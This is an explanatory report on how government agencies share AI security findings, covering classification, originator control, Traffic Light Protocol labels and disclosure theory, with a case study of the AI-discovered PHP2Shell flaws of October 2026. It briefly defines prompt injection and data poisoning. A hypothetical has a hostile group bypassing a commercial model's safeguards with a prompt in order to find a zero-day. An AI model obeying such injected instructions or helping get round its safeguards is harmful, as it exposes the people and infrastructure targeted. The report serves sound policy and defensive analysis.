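# How governments share AI security findings with other agencies, allies and the public

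## What governments learn about AI security threats and who they can tell

Government agencies that work on computer security and artificial intelligence (AI) learn things that other people need to know, such as that a common program has a security flaw, that a new AI model can break into a company's network, or that a criminal gang has begun to write its malware with AI. They share some of this with other agencies, companies, allied governments and the public, and keep the rest secret. Even close allies differ on what to share. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which gave the results of its hacking tests on a model from the US company Anthropic. In June, White House officials told AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its assessments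 of models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies, but the public no longer received its assessments.

In this field, "AI threat" can mean either an attack that uses AI or an attack on an AI system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assessed the first kind in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to scout victims, look for software flaws, trick people into giving access, produce simple malware and sort through stolen data. In the second kind, a company's chatbot or coding agent is the target or the attacker's route into the company. Prompt injection is one such attack, in which an attacker feeds hostile instructions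 to a model by typing them in or by hiding them in a web page or email that the model will read. Another is data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the material from which a model learns. Budd (2026), a US senator's letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, named prompt injection and data poisoning as ways hostile states could disrupt American infrastructure.

The two meanings overlap when a criminal bypasses a model's safeguards in order to attack someone else with it. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to do this and sell the result as a service. But official documents often cover only one meaning. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is about incidents and flaws in AI systems. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed a week before the news about CAISI, is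 largely about the harm AI models can do to other people's computers.

### Five kinds of finding

A finding is anything a government body has learned about an AI security threat. The narrowest kind is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a weakness in software that an attacker can use. For example, an AI tool might read the code of a hospital booking system and find that anyone who enters an overlong surname can run commands on the server. An exploit is the code an attacker writes to use the flaw. The flaw is a zero-day until the software's maker issues a fix. It then becomes a known vulnerability, and the NCSC explains that attackers from then on depend on finding systems whose owners have not installed the update.

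Indicators of compromise are traces that help defenders recognise an attack, such as internet addresses, domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files. An agency might have three addresses and one file fingerprint from a break-in at a port, along with the hours each was active. A defender can load a list like that into a firewall without knowing who the intruder was. Attacks on AI systems leave their own traces, so CISA asks companies to submit the hostile prompt and the model's answer.

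A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, here mainly in hacking. Testers might build a copy of a small firm's network, plant weaknesses in it, give an unreleased model access and find that it takes control in four out of ten runs. The result is about a model rather than an incident, so nobody has been harmed yet and there is no patch to install. Its significance depends on the set-up, above all on whether anyone was defending the practice network.

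In a threat assessment, the agency uses what it has observed to judge who may attack, how, and how likely an attack is. For example, it might judge that criminals who cannot write malware themselves will probably use AI to extort money from dental practices within a year. The NCSC bases its assessments on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, and it ties words like "likely" to fixed ranges of probability. Outside readers see the combined judgement and usually can't tell which parts rely on classified intelligence.

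Guidance is advice on what to do, such as a two-page notice urging water companies to take their control panels off the public internet. It is the easiest kind of information to release because readers can follow the advice without seeing the evidence behind it, though they have to trust that it is urgent.

### Who holds the findings

The National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ in the UK are intelligence agencies that intercept foreign communications, so they are the most likely to know what a hostile hacking group is planning. They also have the most to lose if the group realises that they know.

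Other agencies exist largely to talk to people outside government. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, takes in reports from companies, checks them, removes identifying details, adds what it knows and passes the result to industry, other levels of government and foreign partners. The NCSC does a comparable job in Britain, but it advises the public from inside GCHQ, the organisation that gathers secret intelligence. In the United States, an intelligence finding has to move from one department to another before CISA can share it.

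The AI testing bodies are newer and smaller. AISI and CAISI examine frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and AISI leaves most defensive advice to the NCSC. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body in the Commerce Department. It changed its name to CAISSI in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its task is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

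Trump's June order added a second testing process alongside this one. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". They consult the Commerce Department, among others.

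### The audiences

The smallest possible audience for a finding is the agency that has it, or just the part that needs it. The next largest is other agencies of the same government. In the United States, agencies meet on AI through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which started with experts from departments including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. More than ten agencies took part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

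Governments can also share findings with companies that have signed testing agreements. CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Each company supplies its model and receives findings in return, and it is best placed to change the model if the test goes badly.

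The next circle is allied governments, and the last is everyone, including attackers. This order is a simplification, since a close ally's intelligence agency may read the full text of a report that a software maker sees only as a paragraph.

### What governs each step outwards

Classification legally restricts who can see the most closely held findings. In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules. An official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, it falls into one of eight listed categories, and the official can describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security. The level is Confidential if the expected damage is less than serious, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The categories include intelligence sources and methods, information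 from foreign governments, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that bear on national security.

Those conditions exclude much information, including any flaw that a private researcher finds and never gives to the government. Officials must also leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, and they may not classify anything to hide a mistake or spare an agency embarrassment. However, they may classify a compilation of harmless items if together the items reveal something that meets the standard. A table of test scores from many AI models might therefore qualify even if a single score would not.

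Classification determines who may see a document in principle. Originator control, which Americans abbreviate to ORCON, also gives the agency that produced the information a say over where it goes next. The rules are in *Application of Dissemination Controls*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Recipients may share the material within their own organisation, but they need advance permission to send it further or to take investigative, operational or legal action on it. Officials may apply the marking to cybersecurity vulnerability assessments and to information that an ally provided on condition of originator control, but never to unclassified material. Under ODNI's *ICD 710*, the marking carries over when someone copies the text into a new document, unless the originator agrees to remove it.

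There is a sound reason for these restrictions, since an exposed source stops producing intelligence and an ally whose secrets leak stops sharing them. But the restrictions also delay wider release. An originator has three days to review a request, or 24 hours if it is urgent, and can generally extend the three days to seven. A week is a long delay if an attacker needs only days to exploit a new flaw.

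Agencies reduce the problem by writing tearlines, versions of intelligence reports that give the substance without identifying the source or the method. The name comes from paper reports, from which a reader could tear off the shareable part. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires tearlines for most threat reports under originator control. Writers may leave out operational details and information that a foreign government shared on certain conditions, among other things, but the facts and judgements must stay consistent with the original. Anyone whose request the originator turns down must get a justification and can appeal.

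The usual tool for sharing unclassified information is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely a recipient may share it. According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, the protocol began in 1999 at the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, a British government body. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines the labels as follows.

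| Label | Who else the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| RED | Nobody; at a meeting, the information stays with those present |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider community, by default other security professionals, but not on public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

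A recipient who wants to share a report more widely than its Traffic Light Protocol label allows has to ask the source. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) states that the protocol is neither legally binding nor a classification scheme. It therefore works only as long as people who break it lose access to later reports. The guide also allows a security team that holds an AMBER+STRICT report to use it to protect an outside organisation, provided the team doesn't show that organisation the report.

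Embargoes and coordinated disclosure control when a finding is shared. An embargo is an agreed period during which everyone who knows of a finding keeps it secret. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the product's maker first and the public later, once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. Without a deadline, the maker may never fix the flaw. Working attack code needs particular care during the wait, and CISA asks its partners to send any that isn't already public through its vulnerability-reporting page rather than with the rest of an incident report.

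### One finding on its way outwards

Suppose the NSA is reading the messages of a foreign hacking group. The group has found a prompt that bypasses a commercial AI model's safeguards, and has used the model to find a zero-day in a remote-access device that water utilities use. They plan to attack in three weeks. The NSA's internal report contains all of this, along with the name of the member whose messages the agency is reading and how it got into his phone. The report is Top Secret and under originator control.

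CISA receives a version that leaves out the man and the phone. It still names the group and includes the exploit, the prompt and the date, so it remains secret, and CISA's staff may not use it to warn water companies. They ask for a tearline. The request counts as urgent because the danger to critical infrastructure is imminent, so the NSA has 24 hours to answer under the ODNI directive.

If the government wants the flaw fixed rather than kept for its own operations, two companies now need different information. The device's maker gets a description of the faulty function and a new demonstration that CISA's engineers wrote, because the group's own code would reveal the interception. It gets nothing about the group, the AI model or the planned attack, and it agrees to an embargo until the fix is ready. The AI developer gets the prompt and approximate dates so that it can close the gap and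 search its records, but not the name of the device. Both sets of papers carry the label AMBER+STRICT.

Allied governments also have water utilities, so their agencies receive a classified summary with the group's name, the type of target, the device and a few internet addresses to watch for. The summary omits the exploit and the prompt, and the allies need American consent to pass it on. If the tip had come from an ally, the restriction would fall on American officials, who presume under the 2009 White House order that any leak of a foreign government's information does damage.

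Twelve days later the maker releases its fix, the embargo ends and CISA posts a notice marked CLEAR. It lists the affected versions and the addresses, and advises owners to update at once. It omits the group's name, the target, the date and the fact that an AI model found the flaw. An engineer at a water company can do her job without those details. But a legislator who wants to know whether AI is already finding zero-days for hostile groups can't find out from the notice, although several agencies in several countries know the answer.

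## When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

In the water-company example, CISA's notice left out the fact that an AI model had found the flaw. Including it would have shown other criminals that the method works, but it would also have alerted legislators and software makers to a new problem. Most decisions about releasing a finding are difficult for this reason, because the same information helps both attackers and defenders, and someone has to judge which side gains more.

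Peter Swire, an American law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, built a model around that judgement in 2004. He started from two slogans. Programmers often say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system isn't safe merely because outsiders don't know how it works. The military slogan, from the Second World War, is that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's answer, which was that each slogan suits different conditions. Disclosure may help attackers a little or a lot, and may help defenders a little or a lot, which gives four cases.

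| | Attackers gain little | Attackers gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders gain a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: choose recipients with care |
| **Defenders gain little** | Public domain: publishing changes little | Military: keep it secret |

Once a fix is available, the list of affected versions belongs in the open source category. The name of a hacker whose phone the NSA is monitoring belongs in the military category. Details of an unpatched flaw belong in the information sharing category, because the software's maker needs them to fix the flaw and criminals could use them to exploit it.

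Swire had explained why programmers and soldiers disagree in an early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He imagined a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. The first trespasser falls in, but the trespasser's friends hear the crash, walk round the pit and perhaps post its location online. Similarly, thousands of people can probe a firewall or a popular program every day with almost no effort, so hiding how it works seldom protects it for long. But a burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning where it is, so the camera keeps working until its owner publishes the pictures. Intelligence about hostile hacking groups often comes from the digital equivalent of hidden cameras.

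### The case for open reporting

The case for publishing more of what governments know rests on five premises. A finding can meet some of them and fail others.

Publishing does more good when there are too many defenders to reach privately. Swire concluded that disclosure helps more where many outsiders use a system, nobody can send a message to friendly users alone, and no chain of command can make them respond. Hospitals, town councils and small firms that run the same remote-access device fit that description, whereas an army can brief its own units and order them to act. A private message is enough when very few people need to act to protect everyone. The owner of a website can repair it for all its visitors, and an AI company that learns of a safeguard bypass can change the model it runs for its customers. A private message isn't enough for software that owners must update themselves,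 or for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep.

The second premise is that attackers often already have the information, or soon will. It is hard to establish how often this is true. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, pointed out that defenders can't easily tell how well the underground trade in information works. If they underestimate what attackers are learning, they will rely on secrets that are no longer secret. Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn. He added that if attackers need only enough information to start experimenting, more of them already know enough, so there is less reason to withhold information.

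Some attackers know much less than others. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research reduces its misuse, and they warned against judging by the most capable attackers alone. A foreign intelligence service may have had a technique for years while ordinary criminals have never heard of it. The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Working exploit code widens that zone to include people with hardly any skill. The case for publishing a description of a flaw is therefore stronger than the case for publishing code that exploits it. Researchers' estimates of how often separate people find the same flaw differ widely.

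Third, an agency can word a finding so that defenders gain more from it. CISA's water notice told owners which versions were affected but did not include an exploit. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar choice for AI researchers, who can release basic results, detailed results, code, data, a trained model or an easy-to-use tool. Researchers can also put extra work into defensive tools and publish those more freely than their other work.

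Careful wording can't remove every risk of publishing. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which catalogues the ways true information can do harm, helps explain why. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which an editor can cut. An idea hazard needs no specifics. For example, demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. An attention hazard can arise even from public knowledge, because attackers have countless options to search through and a warning shows them which ones worry defenders. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers are already using, carries some of this risk because it shows other attackers which flaws have worked.

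Secrecy can draw attention too, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Officials can use Bostrom's catalogue of harms as a checklist, but it isn't enough to decide whether to publish, because he did not estimate how common the harms are or weigh them against the benefits of information.

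The fourth premise is that outsiders can correct errors. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) offered computer security's long experience of this as a lesson for AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They conceded that hiding the design of a well-built system may make it harder to attack, but argued that relying on concealment creates a false sense of security and keeps away people who would have found the mistakes. When NIST chooses an encryption standard, for instance, it requires competitors to publish their designs and invites everyone to try to break them. Researchers broke SIKE, a leading candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, after finding an attack on its underlying method.

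Hall and colleagues, drawing on the security writer Bruce Schneier, caution that openness brings no correction if nobody looks or if the maker ignores what they find. Outsiders also can't check a government finding that rests on classified intelligence, but they can more easily check a capability evaluation. If the agency publishes its method, other testers can try it on models they have access to, and they can compare a forecast that has a date and a probability with events. The premise that openness brings correction therefore gives agencies a reason to publish methods and evidence where they can, since outsiders can correct little in a bare conclusion. It also matters more for government than for business, if Swire was right in 2001 that agencies have strong incentives to keep too much secret because they face no market test.

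Finally, publishing lets citizens judge the agencies' work. Citizens pay for the agencies, live with the risks and vote for the people who decide whether a flaw gets fixed. Sceptics reply that most voters can't assess a technical report, and that a legislative committee with security clearances can question officials in private. Hall and colleagues answered the first point by comparing security with medicine and civil engineering, where people rely on testing, certification and regulation that specialists can examine. Many people benefit from the specialists' reports without reading them.

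The second point is harder to dismiss. A closed committee can discover that an agency has ignored a danger, and can do so without informing attackers, but it can't let independent experts or voters check its conclusion. Such outside checking is a different kind of benefit from a faster patch. Shevlane and Dafoe left civilian control out of their security calculation, along with economic and scientific gains, and noted that such benefits could justify a publication that makes attacks somewhat worse.

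### Where AI findings differ from software flaws

Swire wrote about computer systems in general. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed the case for openness from computer security without checking that it fitted AI. Their main example was GPT-2, a text generator whose largest versions OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics drew on the same field. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that a malicious actor could do the same. A University of Washington team released Grover, its own fake news generator, so that others could prepare defences against it.

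Shevlane and Dafoe judge whether publishing a finding does more good than harm by asking whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they can understand and apply it. For defenders, they ask whether an effective defence exists, how many more people will work on one after publication, and how quickly and cheaply it can spread. A public warning adds nothing if defenders already knew of the danger, for example because the technology has only one obvious misuse.

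Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the weakness completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding an unpublished flaw themselves. Publishing nuclear engineering research in the 1960s helped attackers more, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one. Shevlane and Dafoe thought many AI findings were closer to the nuclear case than researchers assumed. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which a software update can't change.

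Detection tools may not help much either. The Grover team had a detector for machine-written articles, but the articles it missed were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them. Attackers could use a freely available detector to select fakes that it misses.

Whether a fix exists can depend on publication. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze described how anyone with one key to an office building could work out the master key that opens every door. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a poor candidate for disclosure, because owners would have to replace locks by hand all over the world. Crypto-Gram (2003), Schneier's newsletter, took the other side, arguing that the attack was a century old and that several lock designs already resisted it. Those designs were uncommon mainly because customers didn't understand the risk and locksmiths preferred selling flawed systems to admitting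 the problem. On this view, secrecy helped make the fix so expensive, because customers hadn't demanded better locks when they were cheap to choose.

Researchers who want to publish a finding often argue that someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group can make it, and then all of them will publish. They propose that each group ask which rule it wants the whole field to follow. Agencies in allied countries face the same temptation when each expects another to release a finding first.

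The two authors tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their examples mostly concern machines that imitate people, so the conclusion applies unevenly to the findings security agencies hold. A flaw in a booking system has the same patch whether a person or a model found it, so publishing it has the same advantages as publishing any other software flaw. No single patch can stop a method that makes an ordinary model good at hacking, because the method could work against many different programs. A score from a capability evaluation helps attackers less than either, though it may show them which model to try.

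### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula can combine Swire's two effects for a single flaw. Let q be the chance that attackers have the flaw, and m the share of systems that their owners protect in time. The number 0 marks what happens if the agency withholds the finding, and 1 what happens if it publishes. If attackers who have the flaw attack every unprotected system, publishing leads to fewer attacked systems on average when

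q0(1 − m0) > q1(1 − m1)

Suppose a million systems run the flawed program. Attackers have a 30% chance of finding the flaw by themselves, and 5% of systems are safe anyway because of other precautions. If the agency withholds the finding, attackers hit an average of 0.3 × 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 285,000 systems. If it publishes, the attackers' chance rises to 90%, but owners protect 60% of systems in time, so attackers hit an average of 0.9 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 360,000. The agency should therefore withhold the finding. AI can change the answer in either direction, as these invented cases show.

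| Case | q0 | m0 | q1 | m1 | Attacked if withheld | Attacked if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 285,000 | 360,000 |
| AI helps attackers find the flaw | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 570,000 | 360,000 |
| AI also speeds up attacks | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 570,000 | 810,000 |

Publishing is the better choice in the second case because the secret was unlikely to last, but the worse choice in the third because attackers use the announcement before most owners do. With the other numbers unchanged, publishing would break even in the third case if owners protected about 37% of systems in time. Better discovery tools could also make publishing the better choice, even with only a tenth of owners reacting in time, if they raised attackers' chance of finding the flaw without the announcement above about 85%. An agency therefore needs to know whether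 AI helps attackers more with finding flaws or with using flaws that someone has announced.

The two options also differ in risk, which the averages don't show. At the starting point, withholding gives a 70% chance that no systems are attacked and a 30% chance that 950,000 are. Publishing gives a 90% chance that 400,000 are attacked. An official who most wanted to avoid the worst outcome might publish, even though more systems would be attacked on average.

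The formula's largest omission is partial disclosure. Suppose the agency informs the maker first, automatic updates protect 80% of systems, and only then does the agency publish. The average falls to 180,000, which beats both options in all three cases, provided no attacks happen during the wait. Coordinated disclosure follows this logic, and Hall and colleagues report that security researchers widely favour such a staged process over an immediate public announcement. Restricted circles also have drawbacks. Shostack noted that information moves more easily through a public market than through a controlled one, and a small firm may never hear that the controlled market exists.

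Timing also matters, because two policies that expose the same number of systems can expose them for very different lengths of time. Crypto-Gram (2001) plotted the danger from a flaw over time and called the area under the curve the window of exposure. The danger jumps when someone writes an attack tool that unskilled people can use. It falls when the maker issues a patch, but never reaches zero because many owners don't install it.

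The formula also leaves out how each decision affects later ones. A researcher who reports a finding to an agency and hears nothing more may go straight to the public next time, and readers may ignore warnings from an agency that has hidden things before. Openness might even deter attacks. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* reported an argument by Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith of Harvard that attackers who have spent time and money on a flaw in common software will avoid companies known to share attack data, because they don't want others to learn of their method. The argument is theoretical, and it applies less to a spy who wants to get into one particular ministry than to attackers who can choose among many similar victims.

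### What the older studies measured

The formula requires numbers that researchers have found hard to obtain. The older studies were mostly about whether disclosure makes software companies patch faster and whether it leads to more attacks.

Schneier argued in 2003 that before publication became routine, vendors relied on secrecy and would not spend the time or money to fix flaws. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang used flaws from the early 2000s to test whether disclosure leads to faster patching. They concluded that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

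They also shared data, which Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than those disclosed only to the maker, possibly because finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and companies fixed dangerous flaws first. The blog therefore adjusted for severity, year and type of vendor with a Cox model, which estimated how likely a flaw was to be patched at each moment if it hadn't been patched yet. It concluded that patches took 35% longer on average under private disclosure, or 63% longer in a revised model.

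That conclusion is doubtful. The Cox model estimates how soon a patch is released, and the averaged effect of private disclosure is positive, which normally means that patches arrive sooner. The model also fitted poorly, according to the blog itself. The reanalysis is weak evidence for either side, though it shows how badly a simple comparison can mislead. Comparing patching speeds for flaws inside and outside CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities raises a similar problem. CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it, so owners of affected systems would have reason to patch quickly even without the list.

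Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, and patched. They used records from the Honeynet Project, whose members run decoy computers to observe intruders. They found that releasing a patch reduced attacks if the flaw was already public, but set off a spike that then faded if the flaw had been secret. A patch is itself a disclosure, since attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. An agency therefore can't keep a flaw from attackers just by having the maker patch it without an announcement.

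*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that their finders disclosed in full to the public with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The total volume of attacks did not change, according to a course summary from Temple University, but they came in a shorter, more intense burst. Such a burst does less damage than a long series of attacks if most owners patch within days, and more if they take months. In 2026, owners have much less time to patch before attacks begin than they did when researchers collected these data.

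## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and the shrinking time to patch

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites, including every site built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released an emergency fix for two flaws, which security companies call PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI and kept them under embargo for ten weeks, but the embargo broke in its last days. The case is therefore a useful test of the advice to tell the software's maker before telling the public.

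### A stalled repair and a broken embargo

The PHP Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, had known of a problem since 2024. A developer noticed signs of it after an outside audit, but nobody could see how to exploit it. The security team feared the consequences of releasing a faulty fix, and the work stopped and restarted for months. In a statement carried in ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), the foundation blamed a structural failure in its decision-making and resources. It has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

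On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's models at the PHP Foundation's request. By 11 August, a Calif researcher had found a practical way to take over a server, and OpenAI staff reported the same weakness that day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The Google-owned security company Wiz reported another way to attack PHP on 24 August, after its own AI-assisted search. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* reports that Calif used a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the first findings and an unreleased OpenAI model for the exploit.

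Wiz's account suggests that AI contributed much of this work. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Wiz's researchers as writing that the exploit needed a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Wiz also said that one of its researchers did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. Wiz, Calif and OpenAI all gain from such claims, but PHP's own developers saw no way to exploit the flaw for two years, which supports them. Skilled people still mattered, and The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Ryan Austin, the Calif researcher, cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

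The fix required major changes to PHP's core, and the maintainers planned to release it on 22 October. The table follows the timeline in Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the foundation's account and Fastly's own web traffic records. Amazon's two observations come from a company statement quoted in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026).

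| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on a forum and social media, without technical details |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves it forward a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif posts a video of its exploit at work by mistake, then deletes it |
| About 23:00 | Protective advice for a few infrastructure companies may have leaked |
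| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the day's first demonstration exploit |
| 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scan by a tool named after the flaws |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes files that contain the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

The man who posted the reference numbers was a self-employed consultant with no link to the companies involved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, as her own contact had told her. The news had therefore passed through at least two people without the restriction attached. Traffic Light Protocol labels are meant to prevent this, but they work only if people pass them on with the message.

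Many organisations switched off their sites while they updated. The BBC and Wikipedia took down parts of their websites. Britain's cybersecurity minister told parliament that 32 government services had gone offline, largely as a precaution. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* notes that the Australian Signals Directorate took down cyber.gov.au, which carried its advice on the flaws.

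Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the following day. Such counts overstate the danger. About a third of the traffic Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaws carried a label such as "authorized exposure check", which suggests that owners and researchers were looking for weak servers. DT Next's *What Is PHP?* reports that on 22 October the risk-intelligence company Dataminr knew of no successful attack and said the exploits in use did not work.

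By 26 October attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that the researcher Adel Karimi ran to observe them. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that a second expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the result. Check Point, which sells network security equipment, traced attacks on its own devices back to 30 October, and some of the intruders left destructive tools behind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers also used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government. Three weeks after the fix, though, the consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that he had seen no intelligence suggesting mass exploitation, but that earlier break-ins might still come to light.

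### What the agencies knew and what they told the public

OpenAI said that it and its partners had brought CISA, the National Cyber Director's office, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force and foreign partners into the response, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes the same contacts, but neither article dates them or names the foreign partners. The record therefore does not show how long CISA had known about the flaws or which allies knew.

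The first public warnings came after the leak and before the fix. On 20 October CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, told website owners to prepare to patch at once and to consider taking their sites offline if they couldn't, as The Straits Times' *Patch or go dark* reports. The NCSC gave similar advice in a warning quoted in LBC's *Websites across whole internet may go dark*. Australia's Signals Directorate opened its alert by saying it was aware of "media reporting" about the flaws, as quoted in iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026). That wording doesn't show whether the Directorate had already been told about the flaws, because an agency keeping to the embargo would have written the same thing.

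These early alerts added little to what had leaked. PHP's maintainers had not yet named the affected versions. CERT-EU and the Australians gave the range as PHP 5 onwards, as the leaked forum post had, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. But the alerts did confirm the danger and tell owners that a fix was hours away, so a hospital could keep its engineers at work that evening.

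Once the fix was out, CISA and the NSA could give more specific advice. They advised owners to list every system that relies on PHP, patch those facing the internet first, and watch for signs of intrusion such as PHP starting a command shell or downloading tools. CISA told owners of unsupported versions to take them offline. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* and ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* both summarise the advice. Neither mentions attackers' addresses, suspects, the part AI had played or how long the agencies had known, but most owners could protect themselves without this information.

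A more important omission was the attempt of 17 October. CISA said on 21 October that it had not observed exploitation. Late that day Amazon revealed the attempt and advised anyone checking for a break-in to search their records back to at least 17 October, according to マイナビニュース's *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026). An owner who had only CISA's statement would have had little reason to look for an intruder who broke in before the fix. It is unclear whether CISA knew of Amazon's observation when it issued the alert.

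On 25 October Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, withdrew its earlier view that an attack on a European government body involved these flaws. Its researchers had found that the attackers broke in through a vulnerable PHP application, but they could not confirm that the attackers used PHP2Shell to do it.

### Why a fix is also a disclosure

As the older attack records suggested, a patch can reveal a secret flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. Suppose the new version of a hospital booking system rejects surnames of more than 100 letters and the old version accepted them. A reader can infer that long surnames were the problem, even if the maker has announced nothing. PHP's source code is public, which makes comparison easy. If software is distributed only as compiled files, a specialist can compare those instead, with more effort. The comparison greatly narrows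 the search for a working exploit, though it doesn't produce one.

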